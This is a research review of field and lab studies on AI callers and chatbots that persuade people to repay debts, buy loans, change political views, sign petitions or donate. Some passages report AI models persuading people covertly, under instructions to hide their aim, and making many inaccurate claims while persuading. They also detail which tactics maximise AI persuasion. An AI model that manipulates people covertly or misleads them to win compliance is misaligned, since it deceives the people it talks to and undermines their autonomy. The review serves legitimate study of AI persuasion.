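Disclosure made drivers less likely to respond but had no clear effect on how many were interested in the order, perhaps because it mostly put off drivers who would have declined anyway. Even with the more humanlike voice, disclosure lowered the response rate by about 5 points, but interest stayed well above the level for the plain bot.

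These drivers probably reacted so differently from the loan customers for several reasons. Drivers make their living from loads, so the call offered them work. The bot also asked for very little. When drivers asked about the price, it told them that someone would discuss it with them later, and the platform usually offers each order to about ten drivers. Saying yes therefore meant agreeing to another call, with a person. Xu and colleagues measured this interest, while Luo and colleagues measured completed purchases.

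The disclosure could also have been clearer. In the sample recordings, the bot introduces itself as "an AI customer service" and, in the next sentence, as "the dispatcher," so some drivers may not have realized they were talking to a machine.

A bot called every driver in the trial, so the trial doesn't show whether human dispatchers would have done better. It suggests that disclosure matters less when people already want what the caller offers. Voters who want to know where to vote may care less about whether they are talking to a bot than voters who have to be persuaded to vote.

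### Calls to late borrowers

Repaying a debt resembles voting more than accepting a loan does, because it is a burden and people can promise to do it without following through. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a large Chinese online lender that uses both human and AI callers in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* Their data cover debts that went into collection between April 2021 and late 2022.

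The AI callers used speech recognition to sort each reply into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay, asking for more time or denying the debt. They answered from a script, in a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily tell was a machine's. They asked for payment within two hours, accepted the end of the day as a compromise, and warned of consequences such as a worse credit record. The human callers also had templates but could depart from them.

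The first of two experiments relied on the lender's own rules for assigning callers. The lender left nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of remaining principal to AI callers permanently, while humans took over larger debts by the sixth day. People who owe 299 yuan are much like people who owe 301, so a jump in repayment at the threshold is probably due to the callers. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The lender had never made the rule public, and borrowers just above and below the line were similar in age, sex, education and credit score.

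The second experiment covered 147,424 larger debts, all owed by people who were late for the second time. The lender randomly chose half of the debts for AI callers to handle on days 2 to 5, with humans taking over from day 6. Humans handled the other half throughout.

Choi and colleagues measured how much of the overdue amount borrowers had repaid, counting later payments slightly less. The table shows how many percentage points behind the AI group was in each experiment.

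| Days past due | AI permanently (debts near 300 yuan) | AI on days 2 to 5, then humans (larger debts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.8 | −8.8 |
| 5 | −5.0 | −12.1 |
| 10 | −7.8 | −2.3 |
| 30 | −9.2 | −0.8 |
| 90 | −6.5 | −0.7 |
| 360 | −4.6 | −0.7 |

The first column needs care because about 80% of debts just above the threshold also started with AI callers. The gap on day 2 was 3.8 points when only a fifth of those debts had a human caller. That would imply a 19-point gap if all of them did, more than twice the randomized estimate. The threshold comparison is therefore more reliable for the long run than for the first few days.

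When AI did the calling permanently, the gap peaked at about 9 points after a month and then shrank by half. By then the human callers had collected most of what they ever would, while the software kept calling almost twice a day for a year, so repeated calls may have partly made up for each one being less effective.

The gap also varied with borrowers' credit scores, shrinking to about 2 points in the long run among people with good scores but staying larger among people with poor scores. Choi and colleagues suggest that people with good scores mainly needed a reminder, which AI could provide, while those with poor scores needed persuading.

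AI calls collected less than human calls but cost almost nothing. After subtracting callers' pay, humans still did slightly better on larger debts when each debt was weighted by its size. For small debts, the difference was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. These figures exclude the cost of developing the software and of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 callers.

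Part of the human advantage came from social pressure. Human callers were more likely to phone a borrower's parents or colleagues, but starting in April 2022, the lender stopped all such calls in the first few days. The gap through day 4 fell from 13.3 points before that change to 9.4 points after it, so most of the human advantage must have come from something else.

### Does a promise to a machine bind less?

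Choi and colleagues think part of the answer is that a promise to a machine feels less binding. Their evidence comes from the first call each borrower answered on day 2 of the randomized trial.

| Outcome | AI caller | Human caller |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to repay | 44% | 65% |
| Repaid the same day, among those who promised | 34% | 54% |
| Repaid the same day, among those who didn't promise | 22% | 28% |
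| Repaid the same day, all borrowers | 27% | 45% |

AI callers got 21 percentage points fewer promises to pay, but this accounts for little of the gap in repayment. If 65% of their borrowers had promised and kept their promises at the same rate, same-day repayment would have risen only from 27% to 30%. Most of the remaining gap comes from people who promised the software they would pay and didn't pay that day.

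Differences in what counted as a promise don't explain this. The AI counted only promises to pay the same day, while human callers also counted promises to pay the next day, which should have made same-day payment less common among borrowers who promised a human. A research assistant read 100 transcripts that the AI had labeled as promises and found no promise in 16 of them. But even if that 16% paid at the same rate as people who hadn't promised, the rate among real promisers would be only 37%, compared with 54% for humans.

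A better alternative explanation is that borrowers may have paid because they got a follow-up call, rather than because they felt bound by their promise. Human callers who got a promise to pay phoned again after about an hour and a half on average, while the AI called back after more than three and a half hours. One hour after the first call, people who had promised a human were only 3 percentage points more likely to have paid than people who had promised the AI. By the end of the day, the difference was 20 points.

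Choi and colleagues estimated the effect of timing by comparing human callers who phoned more often with those who phoned less often. They estimated that the AI's slower calls and follow-ups explain about 3 of the 8.8 points by which it trailed on day 2, though the part due to follow-ups is not statistically significant. Timing probably matters, but most of the gap remains unexplained.

Another possible explanation is that the software handled conversations badly, and the transcripts offer plenty of evidence for this. When one borrower said that a typhoon had left many people stranded, the AI asked for confirmation of payment within two hours. When a borrower's friend explained that the borrower was in detention and couldn't be reached, the AI gave instructions for paying through the app. People may say "uh-huh" just to end a call like this, and the software might record that as a promise.

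Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. AI calls were no more likely than human ones to end within ten seconds, so borrowers weren't hanging up as soon as they heard the voice. AI calls were shorter on average, but in the lender's first round of calls each morning they were longer, at 29 seconds compared with 24 for human calls. Even in that round, the AI got 22 points fewer promises and 17 points less same-day repayment.

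The lender also upgraded the software five times and randomly assigned debts to the versions in use at the time. The fourth version got promises from about 12 percentage points more borrowers than the first, but collected only 3 points more of the overdue amount by day 5. The fifth version got 11 points fewer promises than the fourth and collected about as much. So getting more promises had little effect on how much people paid. Promises to a machine may mean little, or the versions may have differed in what they counted as a promise.

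Humans stayed well ahead of the AI through all its upgrades. This is only weak evidence against the poor-software explanation, because the upgrades mainly improved how well the AI understood speech. It still had only a stock answer for a typhoon, so the upgrades did not bring it much closer to a human caller.

The debt study can't separate the two explanations because every AI call came from software that was both limited and obviously artificial. Luo and colleagues did separate them by changing only whether customers knew they were talking to software, and found that this knowledge alone had a very large effect. It probably had some effect on borrowers too. Both explanations are probably partly right, in that the software was poor and people felt less obligation to it, but how much each contributed is unknown.

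The weakness of promises made to a machine may matter less to a turnout campaign than it did to this lender. Asking people to promise to vote made no clear difference to turnout even when the caller was human, so a campaign that switched to software would have little of that effect to lose.

### The damage a year later

Borrowers who dealt with AI callers for four days and with humans from then on had repaid slightly less a year later than borrowers who dealt only with humans. The gap was 0.7 points, or about 1% of what the all-human group repaid, and it hardly changed after the first month.

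Choi and colleagues checked whether any weak start has this effect. Human callers collected 1.5 points less on the first day when it fell on a weekend, and inexperienced callers collected 1.1 points less than senior ones. Both gaps disappeared within days. This suggests that AI contact does some special harm, but the AI's first-day deficit was about six times the larger of these gaps. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an equally ineffective human might have done the same damage.

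The AI group was also more likely to miss later payments. The next month, 62.7% of that group were late, compared with 60.4% of the group that only humans had called. The difference was still 1.3 percentage points for the twelfth payment. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a more general alienation from the company.

At least some of it has a simpler explanation. The lender kept borrowers in their original groups, so those in the AI group who were late again usually got AI callers first again. More than 60% of the AI group missed the next payment, so most of them soon went through a second round. Later missed payments may therefore reflect repeated AI calls, or borrowers learning that a late payment at first brings only a call from a machine. The 0.7-point gap on the original debt doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence of lasting harm from a single exposure.

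### Callers built on language models

Language models have removed many of the limits that made the Chinese software clumsy. They can understand and respond to an unexpected excuse, and companies have begun to use them for debt collection. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) reports that voice agents built on these models now handle customer calls. The question is whether people now pay as readily after talking to one as after talking to a person.

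Much of the newer research measures performance in simulations or how well conversations read, rather than whether borrowers keep their promises. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with human negotiators in simulations based on altered records, and its method would need further validation before use with real debtors. *Everyone is unique* (2026) describes DebtGPT, a negotiating agent trained both to recover money and to treat debtors well. Another language model scored how well DebtGPT's conversations went, after a check on 200 dialogues found that such scores were usually close to those of human raters.

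Other work is closer to real calls. *A Diverse and Effective Retrieval-Based Debt Collection System with Expert Knowledge* (2025) describes a system that chooses its replies from a library of scripts written by a language model and reviewed for inappropriate content. Its developers tested it online and reported more effective responses. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on persuasive voice bots, in which statements worked better than questions, and gentle and stern tones worked better than a flirtatious one. Wording and delivery therefore matter for bots, as they did for human phone banks. But comparing bots with each other doesn't show how close their results come to a human caller's.

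These results don't show whether the gap Choi and colleagues found has closed. Better conversation should have narrowed it if poor software was the main cause. If people feel less obligated to a machine, fluency would help mostly by making the machine harder to recognize, and clearly telling people they are talking to one could undo much of that gain.

The law may also keep some callers from using their new fluency. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues built a Thai debt-collection agent that must confirm it is speaking to the debtor before it mentions the debt, and must then identify itself and the creditor. To keep it within such rules, they let it speak only sentences from an approved list. It can follow a conversation much better than the Chinese software of 2021 could, but it can talk about a typhoon only if someone has approved the sentence in advance.

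## AI conversations that change opinions and prompt action

Most research on persuasion by language models has measured only what people think just after a conversation. Two large studies published in 2025 found that a few minutes of text chat can change political opinions considerably. Research in 2026 found that such chats also get people to act, but the arguments that changed the most opinions did not produce the most action.

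### Opinions about policy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran what was then the largest study of AI persuasion, published in *Science* as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In three survey experiments, British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The study included 42,357 individuals, and the usual figure of 76,977 participants counts people again each time they took part. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for one side, and rated their agreement again. The models argued for 707 positions in total. People could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but the average chat lasted nine minutes.

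The chats moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About two-thirds of the effect came from arguments that could have been printed on a leaflet. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a chat with the same model added another 2.9. With the later GPT-4.5, a message moved opinions by 6.9 points and a chat added 3.6. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller American study, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A small study can easily miss a 3-point difference, so the two results may not conflict.

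The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with facts. Hackenburg and colleagues told each model to use one of eight approaches. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the approaches, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point, while using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.

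One of the eight approaches was deep canvassing, in which the model first drew out the person's own views. It did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. In the immigration experiment, by contrast, human canvassers succeeded with stories but not with arguments alone. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such techniques may work less well when a machine uses them, for example because people think it has less empathy. The topics also differed, and new facts may matter more to someone with a loose opinion about rail fares than to someone who dislikes immigrants. A chatbot can also supply many more facts than a canvasser. One version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when the researchers told it to use facts.

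Across the study, 81% of claims were accurate, but accuracy for that version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because another model was no more persuasive when told to make things up. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by about 16 points, or 26 among opponents, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

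A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or 3 to 4 points. That is at least 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for deep canvassers. A chatbot that people agree to talk with may therefore change opinions at least as durably as a trained canvasser. However, the canvassers were trying to reduce prejudice, which is probably harder than changing opinions about policy.

### Opinions about candidates

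People usually know more about presidential candidates than about policy details, so a chatbot has less to tell them about the candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots in three national elections (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). They randomly assigned each participant to a bot that supported one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a Nature Asia press release (*Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

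The table shows the difference in candidate preference between people who had talked to one bot and people who had talked to the other, on a scale from 0 (full preference for one candidate) to 100 (full preference for the other), with 95% intervals. In Canada and Poland, some of the bots had instructions to avoid facts and evidence.

| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups | Gap when the bots avoided facts |
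|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.2 |

Each gap combines the effects of two bots arguing for opposing sides. A campaign argues only one side, so if it talked with everyone it could expect about half the gap, or 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries. It would do better by concentrating on the other candidate's likely supporters. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that American bots that discussed policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Donald Trump. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of the television and online ads tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* studies,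 told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect," though larger than an ad would have.

Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots on about 500 people in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalize some psychedelic drugs. Among people without strong views, those who talked with a bot arguing for legalization ended up 23 points more supportive than those who talked with one arguing against it. Human campaigns also do better on ballot measures, probably for the same reasons.

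The American chats also changed how people said they would vote. The share who would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a chat with the Harris bot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a chat with the Trump bot. Both figures are above the 0.6-point average for human contact late in a general election. But Lin and colleagues asked people minutes after the chat and about two months before the election, while the human figure comes from surveys much closer to election day. In Ohio in 2016, canvassing seemed to work in August, but the gain didn't last.

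Most accounts overstate how certain it is that the chatbots' effect lasted. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, write that about a third of the effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues reached this figure by checking whether the people whose preferences had changed most during the chat were still the furthest from their original position at the follow-up. They argue that this method is more sensitive than comparing the two groups again. However, it can show persistence where there is none, because people don't rate the same opinion identically every time, so a second rating helps predict a third even if nothing has persuaded them in between.

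The direct comparison avoids this problem because it relies on random assignment. In that comparison, 26% of the original gap in candidate preference remained, but the follow-up sample was too small to distinguish that from zero. People who had talked with the Harris bot were still 3 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris (0.4 to 5.5). There was no such difference in support for Trump. The *Science* study is better evidence that a chat can have lasting effects, but it tested opinions about issues, not candidates.

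Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote at all. In the United States, supporters of a candidate rated their own chance of voting about 2.5 points higher after talking with that candidate's bot. Talking with the opponent's bot made no clear difference. There was no clear overall effect in Canada, and an effect for only one of the two candidates in Poland. At least half the Americans had already put their chance of voting at 100%, so their ratings couldn't rise. Stated intentions are also a poor measure of whether people actually vote.

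### Real petitions and real money

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions instead of intentions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. They assigned each person one of eight real petitions, such as the Electoral Reform Society's petition for proportional representation or the civil liberties group Liberty's petition against facial recognition.

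Most participants then chatted for about seven minutes with a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. The model had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing that this was its aim. The control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling or water fluoridation. Afterward, everyone could open the petition in a window inside the survey. To sign, they had to enter their first and last name and email address, agree to get updates from the organization and press a button. Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

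They also gave people several chances to help the organization behind the petition. In the first experiment, participants could donate part of a bonus that ranged from 50p to £4 and raise up to £3 more by clicking on the screen, at 3p a click. At the end, they could redirect the money to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In the second, they chose who should get 25p. The table shows the difference between the persuasion and control groups.

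| Outcome | First experiment (8,000 responses) | Second experiment (9,950 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 12.8 points | 19.7 points |
| Directed the money to the petition's sponsor | 11.3 points | 6.1 points |
| Share of the bonus donated | 4.9 points (8p) | Not measured |
| Clicks to raise money | 2.3 | Not measured |

The effect on signing was large and fairly consistent across the petitions. The evidence on effort, measured in clicks, is much weaker, because the effect was no longer statistically significant when a petition on child poverty was excluded. Many more people signed, but on average they donated only 8p more and made two or three more clicks. These outcomes have different units, but they suggest that the chats had less influence on more demanding actions.

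It is unclear why the second experiment had a larger effect on signing. The researchers had added new persuasion strategies, but these can't fully explain the difference, because the one strategy they used in both experiments also gained more the second time, about 16 points instead of 12. They had also changed some of the models and petitions.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with those of other petition experiments and concluded that the effects of their AI conversations equaled or exceeded many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. The petitions and settings in those studies varied widely, so a trial that compares AI directly with professional canvassers would be a better test. Their experiments also had no group that read a simple written appeal, so part of the 12.8- or 19.7-point effect may have come from participants spending a few minutes thinking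 about the cause, which a good leaflet might also prompt.

### The best arguments got the fewest signatures

Hackenburg and colleagues found little relationship between how much a version of the conversation increased support for the petition and how much it increased signing. If changing people's minds is what gets them to sign, the versions that changed the most opinions should also have produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, which compared 15 versions (five models with three types of instructions each), the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. In the second, which compared eight strategies, it was 0.18.

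Neither correlation differs clearly from zero, but each experiment compared so few versions of the conversation that the true relationship could still be sizable. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The correlations also compare versions of a conversation rather than individuals, so a person who comes to support a petition may still be more likely to sign it.

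The results for factual arguments are more convincing. In the first experiment, instructing the AI to give facts about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions, but the two were about equally effective at getting people to sign. In the second, giving facts was again among the best strategies for changing opinions but gained fewer signatures than any other. In both experiments, versions from which people reported learning more also changed their opinions more, with correlations above 0.8, but did not produce more signatures.

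| Strategy in the second experiment | Gain in signing (points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the model choosing among them | 23.7 |
| Making a specific plan to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The effects of the other four strategies, which included emotional appeals and asking people to imagine regretting not acting, fell between those in the last two rows. The combined strategy did best, but its lead over planning could be due to chance. Even the worst strategy had two-thirds of the effect of the best, so the strategies' common features probably mattered more than their differences. All of them drew attention to the cause and led up to a request to sign.

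The strong result for planning is odd, because planning questions are supposed to help people follow through later, and this petition appeared moments after the chat, when people had little time to forget it. The questions may have worked here by getting people to agree to something specific. If so, the result adds little to the weak evidence that planning questions raise turnout.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the chats changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and affected signing mainly among those who did. This could explain why the two effects were unrelated. An opponent who moves from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale still has no reason to sign, while a strong supporter who has no room to move up the scale may not have signed yet. The researchers had not planned the first version of this analysis in advance, but a check suggested that the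 pattern did not arise only because supporters were already at the top of the scale.

The pattern matches the distinction between persuasion and mobilization in elections. The American chats about candidates also fit this distinction, changing preferences mainly among opponents and intentions to vote only among supporters. A campaign that chose its chatbot by testing which one changed the most opinions could therefore choose one that is poor at increasing turnout.

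### A signature now or a vote next week

The petition experiments made it unusually easy for people to act on a good intention. They could sign within moments of the chat, on the device they were already using, with no inconvenience beyond some typing and a few unwanted emails. A voter may have to remember the request for days, find a free hour and travel to a polling place, and the effect of the conversation could fade at any of these steps. In the Chinese debt trial, most borrowers who promised the software they would pay did not do so that day, although paying a debt costs more than voting.

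The participants were also paid about £12 an hour, and at least 96% of those assigned to a conversation finished the survey. The effect per person assigned was therefore almost the same as the effect per person reached, which would not be true of a campaign that texted strangers. People who choose to take paid surveys may also be more willing than others to do what a survey asks. Both groups got the same request to sign, but only one had just spent seven minutes hearing why they should, so some people in that group may have signed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. This is probably a smaller problem for signatures than for opinions, since giving a real name and email address is a bigger commitment than moving a slider.

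One more message is also less likely to matter in an election. Most participants had probably never thought about signing their petition, whereas voters hear about a major election from the news, their families and the campaigns.

A canvasser's conversation adds 3 points to turnout in presidential and midterm elections. To match that, an AI conversation would need to keep only about 15% of the 19.7-point effect on signing, or 23% of the 12.8-point effect, until people had to vote. GPT-4o kept a larger share of its effect on opinions, around 40% after a month, but people can hold an opinion without any effort, whereas an intention to vote helps a campaign only if they carry it out.

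## AI against professional canvassers in text conversations

The petition experiments compared AI with no persuasion, so they could not show whether a skilled human would have done better. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that tested this, with 18,978 typed conversations involving 6,923 people. AI changed opinions more than any group of humans it was compared with, including professional fundraising canvassers, and it raised more money than they did.

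The paper first appeared in June 2026. On November 9 the team released a revised version with a longer title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. As the new title indicates, everyone in the experiments typed, so the results don't show that AI beats experts who can speak or be seen. This limit matters most for the canvassers, who normally work face to face.

### How the matches worked

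Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research, and paid them about £12 an hour. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with one of ten proposals for Britain, such as raising the state pension age, banning social media for under-16s or returning the Parthenon Marbles. As people arrived, software randomly matched them with a human persuader, an AI persuader or a chatbot that discussed something nonpolitical. Human persuaders were online at the same time as the AI, so anyone could get either.

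The two sides took strict turns. People could leave after two turns, and no conversation went past ten. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. People then rated the proposal again on a scale from 0 to 100. The effects below are the differences, in points on that scale, between these people and those who had the nonpolitical chat.

The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They were instructed to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in the *Science* study.

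Nobody told participants whether their partner was human, but many could probably guess, because the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. It is unclear whether such guesses would help the AI or the canvassers. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies. People who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and were persuaded more. But in the Chinese sales calls, customers who knew the caller was a bot bought far less.

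### Laypeople and champion debaters

The human persuaders ranged from random survey-takers to world champion debaters. The table shows how much each group changed opinions and by how many points AI outperformed them.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinions (95% interval) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople selected in a tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 |
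| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the topics a week ahead | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research in all, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves, and the best of them could win £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation.

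In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave returning debaters a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. Debaters could practice against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (−0.5 to 2.5).

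AI's lead over human canvassers was 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed to the proposal at the start and 3.7 points among people who were fairly supportive. Supporters have less room to move up the scale, which may explain much of this difference. Still, turnout campaigns mostly contact supporters, and AI's advantage in changing opinions was smallest among them.

### The canvassers

The 19 canvassers in the third experiment came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. They professionally raised money for causes, although Tadepalli (2026) calls them political canvassers in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, a label that also appears once in the June version of the paper. They earned £140 an hour in the experiment and competed for the same £1,000 top prize as the debaters.

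Across 975 conversations, the canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more, a clear lead with an interval of 4.3 to 7.5 points. People who had won their places in an online tournament did about as well as the canvassers, at 7.2 points, after roughly 13 practice conversations. This suggests either that a canvasser learns very little about persuasion from 10,000 conversations, or that most of what they learn doesn't help when they argue about topics like pensions by text.

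The second explanation seems more likely. Fundraisers learn to judge from someone's face whether to go on, keep people from closing the door and ask for money at the right moment. These skills don't help much with typing an argument about the Parthenon Marbles. The canvassers also had no paid time to research the topics and no say in choosing them.

The fourth experiment was fairer to the canvassers because it tested them on fundraising, the work they do professionally. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The canvassers and the AI each tried to persuade people to donate to that charity. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

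In the November version, AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the £1 bonus compared with a neutral chat, or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points, or about 7p. In the June version, the increases were 17.2 points for AI and 6.4 for the canvassers.

AI therefore appears to have been about three times as effective as the canvassers, but that ratio is much less certain than the finding that AI did better. In the June analysis, the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points, so their true effect could have been close to zero or most of the way to AI's. The interval for the difference, 6.4 to 15.1 points, leaves little doubt that AI was more effective.

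The choice of model and strategy also favored the AI. The researchers used only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it had been the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. They told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy that earlier research on political action had found effective. They then compared it with the average of 18 canvassers. A campaign would choose its software in the same way, so the comparison is realistic, but it doesn't show that every chatbot would beat a fundraiser.

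Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the donation experiment "overstates its own results substantially" because the sums were fractions of a pound. The firm's history supports this objection, since it had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Participants were deciding whether to donate from a small bonus they had just received, which is easier to part with than money from their own bank accounts. The experiment shows that AI can beat canvassers at getting survey participants to donate pennies, but whether it could also persuade someone to give £36 is an open question.

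### Why AI won

The debaters typed about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each one. Seven replies of that length come to about 380 words, compared with about 2,000 from the AI. To test the cause of AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI persuaders in the second experiment to human length and pace, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

Restricting the AI eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the restricted one. Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions, this is strong evidence that length and speed together cause most of AI's lead over debaters. It doesn't show whether length or speed matters more, because the researchers changed both at once.

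Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words persuade because they contain more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The groups of humans and versions of AI that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. As this explanation predicts, the restriction most reduced people's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned. Those ratings fell by almost 12 points each, while ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7.

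The evidence that facts matter is weaker than the evidence that length and speed matter. Nobody randomly varied the number of claims while keeping length the same. The close relationship among humans rests on the averages of four groups, which also differed in skill, pay and preparation.

One comparison also fits the theory poorly. Coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase that implies a total of four to five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims but only tied with them in persuasiveness. When the analysis included the restricted AI, humans were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, though that could be chance (−0.1 to 3.0). Debaters may choose their facts better, or people may stop taking in new facts after the first few.

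Slowing the AI down may also have made it seem more human, since people rated the restricted AI as 7.5 points more humanlike. If people argue less with a partner they take for a machine, as Tomaino found, then seeming human could have reduced the AI's effect. This probably explains only a small part of the 4.2 points, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of having fewer words.

Speed and length don't fully explain AI's lead over the canvassers, who were less persuasive than the coached debaters. AI led the canvassers by 5.9 points, and limiting it to human speed and length reduced its effect by 4.2 points. The difference suggests that AI under the same limits would still have been about 2 points ahead of the canvassers in text, though no experiment tested this directly.

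The cause of the donation result is unknown because the fourth experiment had no restricted version of the AI. The petition experiments give reason to doubt that facts explain this result too, because in those experiments facts about the issue changed many opinions but gained the fewest signatures.

Participants in the donation conversations rated AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques that the researchers asked about, including six that it had no instructions to use. The largest gap was in helping people plan how they would act. AI may have used every technique better, but the ratings can't establish that, because people who like a conversation tend to rate everything about it highly.

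### What remained in September

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants whose conversations had taken place between October 2025 and May 2026 to see how much of the effect had lasted. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

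If the humans' effect of 7 or 8 points had faded at the same rate as the AI's, about 1 point would have remained, which is difficult to detect. The follow-up therefore does not show that AI's effect lasts longer than a human's. It was also not preregistered, so it deserves less weight than the main experiments.

The immediate effect of 12.9 points makes AI look several times as persuasive as a deep canvasser, but after several months the effect falls to 1.9 points and that advantage is no longer apparent. On this scale, 1.9 points is at least 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for deep canvassers, whose topics were probably harder.

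How much this decline matters to a campaign depends on when it talks to voters. A conversation with an AI in May will have lost most of its effect by November, but a campaign that talks to people in the last week before an election needs the effect to last only a few days. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions within minutes and again months later, but not after a few days. The earlier finding that GPT-4o kept about 40% of its effect for a month suggests that much of the effect would last a week.

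### Beating canvassers is not beating canvassing

These experiments compared AI with professional canvassers, but the canvassers were holding text conversations, which lack most of what sets canvassing apart from other ways of reaching people. They didn't meet people at the door, and the people they wrote to couldn't see or hear them and didn't know a human was writing.

The parts of face-to-face canvassing that text leaves out probably matter most for donations. The Chicago charity experiment suggested that many people give to avoid refusing someone in person. A participant typing to a stranger could keep the £1 without refusing anyone face to face. The canvassers' 6.6 points may therefore reflect a fundraiser's skill without the in-person pressure that makes it effective.

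Typing also slowed the canvassers down. The debaters' 54 words in 95 seconds is 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. People usually speak at about 150 words a minute, so a canvasser at the door could say about 240 words in those 95 seconds, not far short of the AI's 294. If AI won mainly by producing more words, much of its lead came from people having to type.

The same arithmetic limits AI on the phone. People can skim a 294-word reply in a chat window, but hearing it read aloud takes about two minutes, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. A voice agent would have to speak at roughly a human pace, and when AI wrote at a human pace in text conversations, it tied with coached debaters. An AI that persuaded as well as they did would still be an excellent caller. But judging from these experiments, AI's lead over human experts would probably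 shrink in speech, even if a human voice added nothing.

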